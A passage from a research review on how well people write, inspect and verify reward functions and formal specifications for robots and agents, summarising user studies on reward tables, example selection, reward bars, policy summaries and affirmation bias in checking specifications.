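| Main study | 15 | 8 of 45 | 21 of 45 | 9.4 / 12.7 | 82 / 149 |
| Clearer videos | 5 | 11 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 9.7 / 10.9 | 93 / 167 |
| Scores for facts only | 15 | 10 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 84 / 120 |

In the main study, people did more than twice as well with rewards as with goals, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. The usual mistake with goals was to include something that was true only in the middle of the video. For instance, a participant would list "the robot is holding the suitcase" as a goal, although the robot had put it down by the end. People were describing the steps of the job, which can go in a table of scores but not in a list of facts about the end state.

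The first follow-up suggests that the poor result for goals in the main study came mostly from confusion about what a goal list means. When it added animations that showed when a fact stopped being true, accuracy with goals rose from 18% to 73%, slightly above the 67% for rewards. Only five people took part, but the increase was large.

The scoring also somewhat favored rewards. The researchers counted 21 reward tables as correct, including four that allowed more than one best path, but they counted incomplete goals as wrong. Under the paper's formal definition, even a table full of zeros is correct, because every path ties for best. Without the four ambiguous tables, the score for rewards falls to 17 of 45, which is still twice the score for goals.

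In the second follow-up, participants gave each fact a single score, with no reference to actions, and worked only on the suitcase task. Accuracy was the same in both formats. Rani and colleagues conclude that the actions in the original table helped people, and that rewards are harder to write without them. The figures don't support this very well, since accuracy with rewards was higher in this follow-up (67%) than in the main study (47%). However, the two studies are hard to compare because the main study used three domains and different people.

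Writing rewards took more effort than writing goals, regardless of accuracy. In the main study, reward tables took almost twice as long to write, and participants rated them as more mentally demanding, effortful and frustrating. Thirteen of the fifteen participants said goals were easier to specify, and eleven found them more intuitive. In a three-person pilot, one participant said of the reward task, "I don't understand, I'm very bad at this."

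The researchers had also expected people to leave things out more often than they put in too much, but again they found the reverse. Of the 21 correct tables, 16 had more scores than the behaviour required. This is only mildly reassuring about forgotten features like lava or the laptop, because the video showed participants everything the agent should do, and they had a form listing every fact they could use, which a designer who forgets the laptop does not have.

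Of the 45 reward tables in the main study, 24 would have produced the wrong behaviour. Participants were not asked to check their tables, but they did rate their own performance in one NASA-TLX question. They rated themselves higher for their goals than for their rewards (14.2 versus 10.2 out of 20), although only 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards.

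## Showing people behaviour and reward bars

How well people can infer a robot's reward from its behaviour depends on which examples they see, so researchers have written algorithms to choose the examples. They have also tested reward bars, both alone and with examples.

### Choosing examples by modelling the viewer

An algorithm that picks examples needs a model of what a viewer will conclude from them. Huang and colleagues treat the viewer as someone who has many possible sets of weights in mind and revises their belief in each one after watching the robot. If w is one set of weights and ξ₁ to ξₙ are the trajectories seen so far, Bayes' rule gives

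P(w | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(w) · P(ξ₁ | w) · … · P(ξₙ | w)

P(w) is the viewer's initial belief about the weights. P(ξ | w) is how likely the viewer thinks trajectory ξ would be if the robot had weights w. The algorithm is given the true weights, so it can compute the robot's best trajectory in every available scene. It picks the scene that most raises the viewer's belief in the true weights, then the next most helpful one, and stops when no remaining scene would raise that belief further or it has ten examples.

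In the simplest version, the viewer reasons perfectly, ruling out every set of weights under which another trajectory would have scored higher and treating the rest as equally likely. Suppose a viewer knows the coffee robot's weights for uprightness and closeness to the table, and thinks its laptop weight could be 0, 0.1, 0.4 or 0.8. Ignoring the laptop, path A scores one point higher than path B. The true laptop weight is 0, so the robot takes path A in every scene.

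| How much farther path B is from the laptop | Laptop weights still possible | Belief in the true weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 0, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 | 1/4 |
| 5 units | 0, 0.1 | 1/2 |
| 12 units | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm would show the third scene and stop. But to rule out a weight of 0.1, the viewer has to notice that path A would then score 0.2 points less than path B, and few people are that exact. Huang and colleagues therefore also modelled less exact viewers. They measured the distance between two trajectories by the difference in reward, by the physical distance, or by whether both follow the same strategy, such as merging in front of another car. A viewer in these models either keeps every set of weights whose best trajectory is close enough to the one shown, or scales each set's probability in proportion to exp(−λd), where d is the distance between those two trajectories and λ sets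 how quickly the probability falls as d grows.

### The driving study

Huang and colleagues tested the models using a simulated car that shared a three-lane highway with one other car. The algorithm could choose from 21,216 scenes, and the reward had five features, including distance from the other car and changes in speed. Online participants watched the examples chosen under one of the models. For each of six new scenes, they then picked which of four trajectories matched the car's driving style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The rating counted for them if they were right and against them if they were wrong. Of 191 people, 161 passed an attention check.

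The model of a perfect reasoner selected only one example. The best of the five approximate models, which ruled out weights by physical distance, led to significantly higher scores (p = 0.025), while most of the others did little better than the perfect-reasoner model. This evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because Huang and colleagues picked the best model after seeing all five results, and a standard correction for five comparisons would require a p-value below 0.01. Showing more examples did not by itself help, since the number of examples was almost uncorrelated with scores (r = 0.03).

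Another 28 people watched eight randomly drawn scenes, as if they had just been around while the car drove. The best model's examples did better than these, but not significantly (p = 0.23). Huang and colleagues then noticed that people who had seen the car use one strategy, such as merging in front, but never the opposite one tended to think it always used the first. These people did worse on tests of the missing strategy than people who had seen neither. The researchers therefore made the algorithm cover every strategy and recruited another group, of whom 53 passed the check. Examples chosen with both the viewer model and the coverage rule did significantly better than the random scenes, though only just (p = 0.049). Random scenes with the coverage rule did not do significantly better (p = 0.159).

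The merging result suggests that viewers do more than infer weights. If a car merges in front when there is room, someone thinking about trade-offs would expect it to brake when there isn't. These participants seem to have seen merging in front as the car's habit instead. An owner who watches the coffee robot pass a laptop safely a few times might likewise conclude that it always keeps clear.

### Surprising examples and practice questions

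People can learn about a reward from a trajectory only by comparing it with what the robot could have done instead. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried to make that comparison closer to the one a person would make. Standard methods compare a trajectory with alternatives that begin with a single different action, many of which would never occur to a viewer. Lee and colleagues instead sampled rewards that the viewer might currently think the robot has, worked out how the robot would behave under each, and showed the trajectory that differed most from those expected behaviours.

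In their example, a delivery robot loses 1 point for every action and 3 for going through mud. It first takes two extra actions to avoid some mud, so the viewer learns that the penalty for mud is at least as large as the penalty for two actions. The viewer might now expect the robot to take almost any detour to avoid mud, so the next example shows it going through mud where the detour would take four extra actions. The viewer can then infer that the penalty for mud is between the penalties for two and four actions.

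The researchers tested this on 216 people recruited online. Participants knew which features counted in each of three grid worlds but not their weights. They watched five to seven examples per world and then drew the robot's best path on six new maps. The surprising examples raised accuracy on the hardest maps from 37% to 44% compared with examples chosen by the older method, but lowered it on the easiest from 90% to 83%. There was no significant overall effect. The surprising examples also took more mental effort. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few examples may have been too far from what people expected.

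The next study, *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024), changed the teaching as well as the examples. It divided 204 people into three equal groups. The first group only watched examples. The second also answered practice questions and saw the correct path after each mistake. The third also received an extra example and further questions on what they had got wrong, until they answered correctly. All three groups saw the same median number of examples and questions.

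Average regret was 0.42 with examples only, 0.29 with practice questions and 0.24 with the full programme. The 43% reduction between examples only and the full programme was significant. Most of it came from the harder skateboard world, where regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33. The three groups gave similar ratings of how well they understood the robot.

In Lee's later comparison, the people who saw only the weights had a regret of 1.07 in the skateboard world, which may have been partly due to a lack of practice. The earlier examples-only group had no practice questions either and averaged 0.62, which suggests that the examples themselves accounted for much of the difference. The comparison is rough because no single experiment randomly assigned people to those two groups.

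*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) tested two further techniques from classrooms. Some participants explained their practice answers in writing, and others found and corrected a mistake in a path. Neither technique significantly improved predictions straight after the lesson or a day later. The study had 39 participants in three groups, and only 30 returned for the second test, so it could have detected only a large effect.

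The written explanations show more about how people reason from examples. Of the 25 people who wrote them, 15 mostly discussed costs and trade-offs, and only two mostly copied what they had seen before. Those 15 also predicted what the robot would do better than most of the others. This supports the idea that viewers infer the reward weights from the examples, although asking people for reasons may have encouraged them to think that way.

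### What examples leave open

Lee and colleagues describe the limits of an example by its behaviour equivalence class, the set of all rewards under which the trajectory shown is still the best one. For a linear reward, these are the weights that satisfy

w · (φ(ξ) − φ(ξ′)) ≥ 0

for every alternative trajectory ξ′, where φ(ξ) holds the feature totals along the trajectory shown. Each example removes the weights that fail the test. A perfect reasoner who has seen all the examples is left with whatever passes every time.

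When the coffee robot takes path A and path B is 5 units farther from the laptop, every laptop weight up to 0.2 is consistent with that choice. That includes all the negative weights, so the viewer can't tell whether the robot ignores laptops or is drawn to them. Showing the same scene again rules out no more weights. To distinguish the two, the algorithm needs a scene in which a robot drawn to laptops would go out of its way to reach one.

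This uncertainty does harm only when the remaining rewards agree in every scene shown and disagree later, as in the lava example.

Choosing examples to teach a reward also differs from choosing them to expose a mistake in it. The owner in the coffee example wants a laptop weight of 0.8. A scene in which path B is only 2 units farther from the laptop would show them the error, because they would prefer B by 0.6 points and the robot would still take A. The teaching algorithm would instead choose a scene that narrows the weight to a smaller range. To look for mistakes directly, it would need the owner's intended reward. Choosing surprising examples may come closest to exposing mistakes, since an owner who assumes that the robot's reward matches their wishes will be surprised when the robot acts against them. But Lee and colleagues used abstract shapes to hide what the objects were, so participants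 had no preferences of their own that the robot could act against.

### Summaries of important moments

Policy summaries don't need a model of how the viewer thinks. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced the best-known method. It scores the importance of each state by the gap between the agent's best and worst actions:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

Choosing between two city streets that lead to the same place scores low, while deciding whether to leave a highway scores high, because missing the exit adds a lot of time to the trip. In the experiments, the algorithm ran the agent through 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept the five highest-scoring moments, with a short stretch of play around each for context. It left a gap between clips so that they didn't overlap.

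Participants watched summaries of two agents and chose which should play on their behalf, earning a bonus whenever they picked the better one. The three agents had been trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS summaries as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were misleading for the easiest pair, because the best agent took more risks early on and some people concluded that it would soon die.

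A weakness of the method is that the five most important moments can all look alike. A second experiment, with 48 people, tested a version that also favours variety. For the pair of agents closest in skill, the odds of a correct choice were about four times as high with this version as with the original.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in both experiments. In the first, for example, people judged the middle pair more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who see a short summary don't realise how much it leaves out.

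All three agents were trying to score points in the same game and differed only in how long they had trained. The experiments therefore show that people can use a summary to recognise a less skilled agent. A skilled agent with the wrong reward is harder to recognise, because it may play confidently and well while pursuing a goal its owner doesn't want. Amir and Amir also warn that a poor agent's Q-values may wrongly indicate which states matter, so low skill, like a wrong reward, can distort the selection.

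### What reward bars add

Reward bars show how much each part of the reward contributes to each Q-value. In an invented example, a robot carrying a cup of coffee can take a short route through a busy hall or a longer, quieter one.

| Part of the reward | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering the coffee | 9 | 8 |
| Spills | −4 | −1 |
| Battery use | −1 | −2 |
| Q-value | 4 | 5 |

The Q-values alone show only that the robot slightly prefers the long route. The bars show that it prefers this route because it saves three points on spills while losing one on delivery and one on battery use. An owner who knows the hall is empty at this hour can see that the −4 is too pessimistic.

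Each bar combines a reward weight with the robot's forecast, so a bar of −4 could come from a penalty of 40 for a spill with a 10% chance or a penalty of 5 for a spill with an 80% chance. Someone who thinks the bar is too large can't tell from it whether to change the reward or the forecast.

In the strategy-game study by Anderson and colleagues, 124 people watched an agent make 14 decisions. Before each decision, they predicted which object the agent would attack. One group saw only the game. The others also saw reward bars, saliency maps, or both. A saliency map highlights the parts of the screen that most affect the agent's estimates. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions.

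Of the three explanation groups, only the one that saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than the group without explanations (p = 0.005). But the bars also seem to have helped on their own. Pooled together, the two groups that saw bars scored significantly higher than the two that didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave weaker evidence of a benefit (p = 0.086).

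The bars also helped some people notice a fault they had not been told to look for. The agent had learned its Q-values while sometimes acting at random, which included attacking its own side. It stopped making random moves after training, but its Q-values still predicted large penalties for harming friends, even when it was attacking an enemy. Eight participants described this error, and all eight had seen reward bars. This is encouraging for error detection, but most people who saw the bars did not mention the fault, and it was in the agent's predictions rather than in the reward itself, which was sound.

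Explanations did not reliably help people predict the next attack. On three of the 14 decisions, people with both bars and maps did worst and people with no explanation did best. One participant without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some with both explanations tried to account for all the information and guessed wrong. The group with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), a longer account of the same experiment, reports that the combination placed a disproportionately high mental load on people.

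### Combining bars with behaviour

Reward bars explain single decisions, so someone has to choose which decisions to explain. Septon, Huber and colleagues, in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used HIGHLIGHTS to choose them. They analysed data from 127 people in a simulated highway study and 159 in a Pac-Man study. In each study, some participants saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS and others saw randomly sampled ones, either as video clips or as still images with reward bars. Participants then judged which of two things the agent prioritised, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane, or whether it was indifferent between them.

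Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both studies, even though participants who saw them had only still images. HIGHLIGHTS clips worked better than random clips in Pac-Man but not in the highway task. Adding HIGHLIGHTS to the bars made no significant difference overall.

It may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The proportion of people who judged its priorities correctly was

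- 55% with bars and HIGHLIGHTS
- 44% with bars and random moments
- 26% with HIGHLIGHTS clips
- 18% with random clips

The uncertainty ranges for the first two overlap. Guessing among three answers would be right about a third of the time, so the clips alone seem to have misled people. For a Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred eating ghosts to eating ordinary pills, the best group was right only 31% of the time.

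Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward bars may have suited this task too well. They had determined what each Pac-Man agent preferred by watching its Q-values and actions over several games, so participants who saw the bars were seeing part of the evidence behind the right answers. They had a good reason not to use the reward's numbers instead. Each ordinary pill was worth 1 point and each ghost at least 20, but the maze had so many pills that an agent with the unmodified reward concentrated on them. Someone who read only the numbers would probably have guessed that it was hunting ghosts.

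Clips can also show what the agent chose not to do. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents a method called COViz. At a chosen moment, COViz makes the simulated agent take its second-best action, then lets the agent continue as usual for a few steps. The viewer sees the actual and alternative outcomes in one video, with a red rectangle marking where the car would have gone. The method picks moments where the agent values the two outcomes most differently.

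The researchers compared COViz, reward bars and a combination of the two on three highway agents with different rewards. In the first study, 115 people each saw either one type of explanation or a plain summary. In the second, 49 people each saw all three types of explanation, with a different agent for each. Participants again had to say which part of the reward the agent gave more weight to.

| | First study | Second study |
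|---|---|---|
| Plain summary | 31% correct | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and bars | 64% | 63% |

In both studies, video and bars together were significantly better than either alone. But the combined display also had more bars, because it covered the agent's second-best action as well as the one it chose, while the bars-only display covered only the chosen action. As in the coffee example, comparing the two sets of bars shows what decided the agent's choice. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the extra bars rather than the video. A group that saw both sets of bars but no video would have settled this.

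Although the combination helped people, 26 of the 49 who tried all three explanations ranked it last. COViz gave the lowest accuracy, but 28 ranked it first. One participant called the combination too confusing. Everyone saw it last, so tiredness may have lowered its ranking. In the first study, average satisfaction was highest for the plain summary, the least useful explanation, though the differences were not significant.

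### When contrasts don't help

COViz shows both sides of the comparison on screen. A contrast can be less useful if people have to remember one side, as they did in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022). Participants used a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, to predict an agent's next move in a maze. A complete tree always gave the action. A contrastive tree sometimes showed only that the agent would do the same as Alice. Participants had memorised Alice's rule, which was to move up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and to stay put if blocked.

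Referring to Alice was meant to save space. When the two trees were the same size, or the complete one was smaller, people generally did better with the complete tree, either answering faster or finding the questions easier. When the contrastive tree was much smaller, there was no significant difference, so the saving in length at best made up for the work of recalling Alice's rule. Of the 87 people recruited, 36 failed the practice questions and were excluded from the analysis, so less capable readers might have found the contrast even harder. The experiment also did not directly test explanations of rewards, because the researchers generated the agent's rules at random and did not train it to maximise anything.

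*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) explains a learned reward by showing two short trajectories that start from the same state, along with the average reward each one receives. In the paper's illustration, a car that drives straight gets 4 and one that swerves gets 2, so a viewer might guess that the reward penalises swerving. The algorithm looks for pairs that are short and similar but differ in reward, start at important moments, and don't repeat what earlier pairs showed.

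Showing the rewards gets around part of the limit on examples. When the coffee robot takes path A, the viewer learns only that A scores at least as much as B, which leaves every laptop weight up to 0.2 possible. If the viewer also learns that the totals are 14 and 13, the difference between the paths gives

2 × (table weight) − 5 × (laptop weight) = 1

Someone who knows that the table weight is 0.5 can work out that the laptop weight is exactly 0, but only if the reward is linear and its features are known. Wehner and colleagues were explaining a learned reward without a list of known features, so a viewer would have to guess which differences between the trajectories mattered.

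The researchers tested this with a neural network in place of human viewers. They trained the network on the explanations and then used it to predict the rewards of new trajectories. Its predictions came closer to the real rewards but did not fully match them. The researchers had generated 1,000 pairs of trajectories and represented each trajectory by 46 handwritten features, such as the average distance from an object. A person would see far fewer pairs and would have to come up with the features themselves.

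## Checking a written specification, and overconfidence

Participants in the studies so far mostly had to work out what an agent would do or what it valued, and hardly any had to judge whether a written objective was right. Researchers have studied that harder task using formal specifications, which state in mathematical logic what a system must and must not do. Unlike a reward, which sets trade-offs, a specification sets constraints, but checking either one requires a person to work out what behaviour follows from a formal statement.

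Researchers who use formal specifications often call them easy for people to interpret. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, examined 25 papers from the previous decade that made this claim. None included an experiment in which anyone other than the authors interpreted the specifications, so Siu and colleagues ran one.

### What a specification allows

Signal temporal logic (STL) describes how measured quantities, such as a robot's position, may change over time. Two of its operators are enough for an example:

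- G[a,b] φ means that φ is true at every moment from a to b.
- F[a,b] φ means that φ is true at some moment from a to b.

Suppose a robot starts at home and has 30 steps to fetch a flag and bring it back without being caught by a guard. Someone writes this invented specification, where ∧ means "and":

F[0,20](at the flag) ∧ F[0,30](at home) ∧ G[0,30](more than 1 square from the guard)

In English, the robot must be at the flag at some point in the first 20 steps, be at home at some point in the first 30, and stay more than one square from the guard throughout. A robot that does the job properly satisfies all three parts, but so does one that walks to the flag and stays there, because it was at home at step 0. Requiring the robot to be at home at some point between steps 21 and 30 would rule out this behavior.

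Siu and colleagues call a specification valid if every plan that satisfies it achieves the goal. Thinking of several successful plans therefore doesn't show that a specification is valid, because a single plan that satisfies it but fails to achieve the goal makes it invalid.

### The capture-the-flag experiment

The 62 participants were volunteers from the general public and members of formal methods research groups, who work with this kind of logic. After a tutorial and practice questions, each judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. Each case showed a starting position in a grid-based game of capture the flag and a specification for the blue team's plans. Participants chose one of three answers: the specification guaranteed a blue win, no plan could satisfy it, or it allowed blue to lose. They earned money for each correct answer.

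The specifications came in three formats. The first was the raw formula. The second replaced the symbols with English words and put each statement on its own line, with indents to show the nesting. The third was a decision tree, in which the reader follows branches according to whether each statement is true.

Participants got an average of 13.6 out of 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing evenly among the three answers would give 33%. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have averaged 50%.

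The format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the main difficulty. Participants tended to prefer the English text, and several said it helped to see what the symbols meant. Complexity made no significant difference either, whether the researchers measured it by the number of symbols (17 to 49) or by the depth of nesting (2 to 4 levels). There was a slight trend towards more mistakes on complex specifications, and all the specifications tested were short compared with what most mobile robots would need.

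### Affirmation bias

Participants were much better at recognising valid specifications than invalid ones. They gave significantly more right answers than wrong ones on valid specifications, a large effect of 0.82 standard deviations, but significantly more wrong answers than right ones on specifications that allowed blue to lose, with an effect size of 1.12. Overall accuracy was 45%, and since people got most of the valid half right, they must have got less than about 40% of the invalid half right.

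Siu and colleagues call this affirmation bias, a tendency to judge a specification correct whether or not it is. They point to older psychological findings that people take longer to process negative information and avoid mental effort. They also suggest that participants may have stopped as soon as they found one winning plan. In the flag example, a reader who does this will picture the robot fetching the flag and coming home, see that the formula permits it, and answer "valid". This shortcut gives the right answer for valid specifications but misses those that allow bad plans as well as good ones, which are the cases the check is meant to catch.

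The scoring may exaggerate the bias, because a participant who realised that a specification was faulty but chose the wrong reason got no credit.

Two other sets of data avoid this problem. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) asked students and researchers whether a given sequence of states satisfied a formula in linear temporal logic, a related language. The answer was yes or no, and nobody had to imagine other sequences. People did better on this task than on capture the flag. But when Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers, they again found signs that mismatches were harder to recognise than matches.

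Stronger evidence comes from software. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, gave 86 Python programmers ten short functions each, every one paired with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if a stated condition is false. The programmers judged whether each assertion correctly described what the function did. They were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. Catching an incorrect assertion took 123 seconds on average and wrongly accepting one took 97, which fits the idea that people approve things to save effort. On one function, though, the accuracy pattern reversed, and 82% of people caught the incorrect assertion while only 18% accepted the correct one.

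These figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the problem is bias. Here a hit is an incorrect assertion that a programmer calls incorrect, so the hit rate is 0.49 and the false alarm rate is 0.26. This gives

d′ = z(0.49) − z(0.26) ≈ −0.03 + 0.64 = 0.61

With the same d′ but no bias toward accepting or rejecting assertions, the programmers would have caught about 62% of the incorrect ones and wrongly rejected about 38% of the correct ones. Removing the bias would have helped, but they would still have missed more than a third of the faults because they had trouble telling correct assertions from incorrect ones.

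When faults are rare, approval from such a reviewer only slightly raises the chance that an assertion is correct. If 100 of 1,000 assertions are incorrect, reviewers with these rates will approve 51 of the incorrect ones and 666 of the correct ones. About 7% of the approved assertions will then be incorrect, compared with 10% before review.

### Would working through examples help?

*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Siu co-wrote, tested whether people check specifications better when they have to produce examples, which educators call active learning. The 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a simpler game, in which a blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of stationary opponents. They could answer only "valid" or "invalid". The specifications were longer than before, at 43 to 97 symbols,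 but used words such as "always" and "eventually" for the operators.

Two groups had to draw paths before they could answer. They had to draw three winning paths that satisfied a specification to call it valid, or one losing path that satisfied it to call it invalid. For one of these groups, the software also rejected any path that broke the specification. A control group only gave answers.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
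|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. The study could easily have missed a useful improvement of ten percentage points, because each group had at most 15 members after the researchers excluded eight people who had given up. The exclusions may also have favoured the control group, which lost four of its 17 members while the feedback group lost one of 16.

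Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing three winning paths may also have focused people on only part of what the specification allowed, and three such paths don't prove that a specification is valid. The paths drawn without feedback support this. When a specification was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn paths that satisfied it. People who correctly rejected it more often drew a path that broke it, so some of them had the right answer without a valid reason. Overall, 34% of the paths drawn without feedback broke the specification.

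One participant took a more promising approach, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and asking whether the specification would stop it. In a separate think-aloud study of ten programmers, Kaufman and colleagues found that people usually looked for failing examples to confirm a suspicion they already had. Participants judged an assertion incorrect 29 times. Eighteen of those judgments involved a failing example, and in 14 of those 18 the person had become suspicious first.

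The follow-up did not reproduce affirmation bias, since accuracy did not differ significantly between valid and invalid specifications. It offered two answers instead of three, which may partly explain the result, because people no longer had to say why a specification was invalid. But Kaufman and colleagues found a large gap without asking for reasons, so this change can't be the whole explanation. The bias seems to be common, but its strength depends on the task.

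### Confidence and expertise

In the 2023 study, participants were slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The difference was statistically significant but only 0.09 standard deviations, so their confidence was almost no help in identifying their mistakes. The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods were very confident overall, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. This group is too small to rule out a modest difference, but Siu and colleagues considered these participants especially overconfident.

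People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the relationship was weak (a rank correlation of 0.28), and some familiar participants scored poorly. The researchers suggest that experts spend more time building specifications than looking for flaws in them, and that training in auditing might help more. Education significantly predicted accuracy when the researchers controlled for the other factors, but not when they tested it alone.

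Later studies give even less support to the idea that experience prevents mistakes. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python or practice at writing assertions improved accuracy. Their participants' average confidence was about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong. Hurley and colleagues found no significant effect of familiarity with formal methods either, but only seven of their participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5. People with more experience in science, technology, engineering or mathematics were more confident, and this link was stronger for wrong answers (0.53) than for right ones (0.32).

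Greenman and colleagues began their project after a robotics researcher made a mistake while introducing linear temporal logic in a talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience, some of whom knew the logic, noticed the mistake.

Explanations can also raise confidence without improving judgement. Kaufman and colleagues showed programmers assertions, some with an English comment describing them. Comments gave no overall benefit, even when they were exact. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, programmers were significantly less accurate than with an exact comment. They were also more confident than with no comment (4.25 against 3.99 out of 5). A reward explanation that shows only the largest weights is similarly incomplete, so it might make people more confident in a reward they have only partly seen.

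### Do these results carry over to rewards?

These results look very different from those of Rani and colleagues, whose participants matched a reward table to the right video 91% of the time. The last column below adjusts for guessing by dividing people's margin over chance by the largest possible margin.

| Study | Task | Options | Accuracy | Adjusted for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rani and colleagues | Match a reward to a video | 3 | 91% | 87% |
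| Siu and colleagues | Judge whether a specification guarantees a win | 3 | 45% | 18% |
| Hurley and colleagues | Judge whether a specification guarantees a win | 2 | 65% | 30% |

The gap probably comes much more from what people had to do with the formal statement than from the number of options, which clearly doesn't explain it. Participants in the reward study compared three behaviours that the researchers had already worked out, while those in the STL studies had to search for a losing plan themselves among all the plans a specification allowed.

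*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) supports this explanation. People with no training in logic could generally understand simple temporal-logic queries about a simulated car's behaviour. However, some ignored the constraints on what happened between the start and the end, so they answered incorrectly when only the constraint distinguished the answers. Most people thus seem able to read a short formal statement, but find it much harder to keep track of everything it permits.

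Affirmation bias also could not have lowered scores in the reward study, because participants chose a video rather than approving or rejecting anything. Siu and colleagues suggest a similar format as a remedy, in which people pick the valid specification from several. An owner checking a single reward must instead decide whether to accept it, which is closer to the task in the STL studies.

Checking a reward could be easier than checking a specification, because the agent takes the plan with the highest total and the owner doesn't need to consider every plan that the reward permits. It could also be harder, because the owner has to compare plans to find the highest total. An owner might instead stop at the first plan that scores well, just as someone checking a specification might stop at the first winning plan. In an invented example, the coffee robot's owner might picture path B, see that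 it scores 13 points, and approve the reward. The owner would find the fault only by also working out that path A scores 14. None of these experiments tested whether people check rewards this way.

Participants in both STL studies also knew exactly what counted as winning. Owners have to supply the goal themselves and may describe it badly. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), people describing in writing how they wanted objects arranged misstated their intentions in a formal language and often left things out in plain English. Specifications inferred from their demonstrations did better. But owners know their homes, can watch the robot at work, and have more to lose from a mistake than a small payment. Siu and colleagues decline to estimate real-world performance from their results because stakes, training and familiarity with the system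 could all change it.

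## Finding the fault in an agent with an explanation's help

People who checked formal specifications saw only a formula, and they often approved faulty specifications. Other experiments gave people an agent to examine, usually with an explanation of its decisions, and asked them to judge it or find out what was wrong. The right explanation often helped a lot, but only some of these agents had a faulty reward.

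### Reward faults and other faults

Suppose the coffee robot carries a cup so close to the laptop that a spill would ruin it. The reward may be wrong because it gives the laptop no weight. Or the reward could be right, but the camera fails to pick out a black laptop on a dark table. The robot could also have trained in a kitchen where the laptop was always somewhere else, so its policy works badly in this one, or it could wrongly predict that the cup will stay level. These four faults cause the same behavior but need different repairs. For example, raising the laptop's weight in the reward wouldn't help if the camera can't detect the laptop.

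Each of these faults also takes different knowledge to find. Anyone who knows the robot's goal can notice that it overlooks something it needs, and anyone who watches the cup can check a forecast. But only someone who knows what the owner wants can tell that a skilled robot with a wrong reward is behaving wrongly. Experiments with blind or badly trained agents can therefore test whether explanations help people locate a fault, but they are weak evidence about whether people would notice a wrong reward.

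### Judging a plan against stated prices

*Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan, 2020) came closest to testing a misspecified reward. Its simulated robot delivers a package across a building while trying to limit travel time, expected collisions and intrusiveness, which rises when the robot drives through private areas. The robot's cost is a weighted sum of the three, which is a linear reward with the sign reversed.

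Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 per second of travel, that defined exactly what the robot should optimize. They then decided whether the robot's proposed route was the best one available at those prices. Half of the routes were, and these served as controls. The researchers had computed the other half using randomly drawn reward weights that didn't match the prices, so the fault lay in the weights.

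Everyone saw the route on a map with its expected time, collisions and intrusiveness. One group also saw one to three alternative routes, each better on one of these measures. For each alternative, they read what it would gain and lose, and that the robot had rejected it because the gain was not worth the loss. In the coffee example, the owner would read that path B passes 5 units farther from the laptop but is 2 units farther from the table, and that the robot doesn't consider this worthwhile. Even an owner who had never thought about the laptop might disagree with that judgment.

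The 99 people with valid answers (49 without explanations and 50 with them) each judged three routes. The odds of a correct answer were 3.8 times as high with explanations, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.03 to 7.12. They were only 0.36 times as high for misaligned routes as for sound ones. Sukkerd and colleagues report these odds instead of percentages, but their regression implies percentages for a typical person and route:

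P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(0.75 + 1.34E − 1.01M)))

E is 1 if the person saw explanations and M is 1 if the route was misaligned. Otherwise they are 0.

| | Correct on sound routes | Correct on misaligned routes | Confidence (0 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 68% | 44% | 2.8 |
| With explanations | 89% | 75% | 3.2 |

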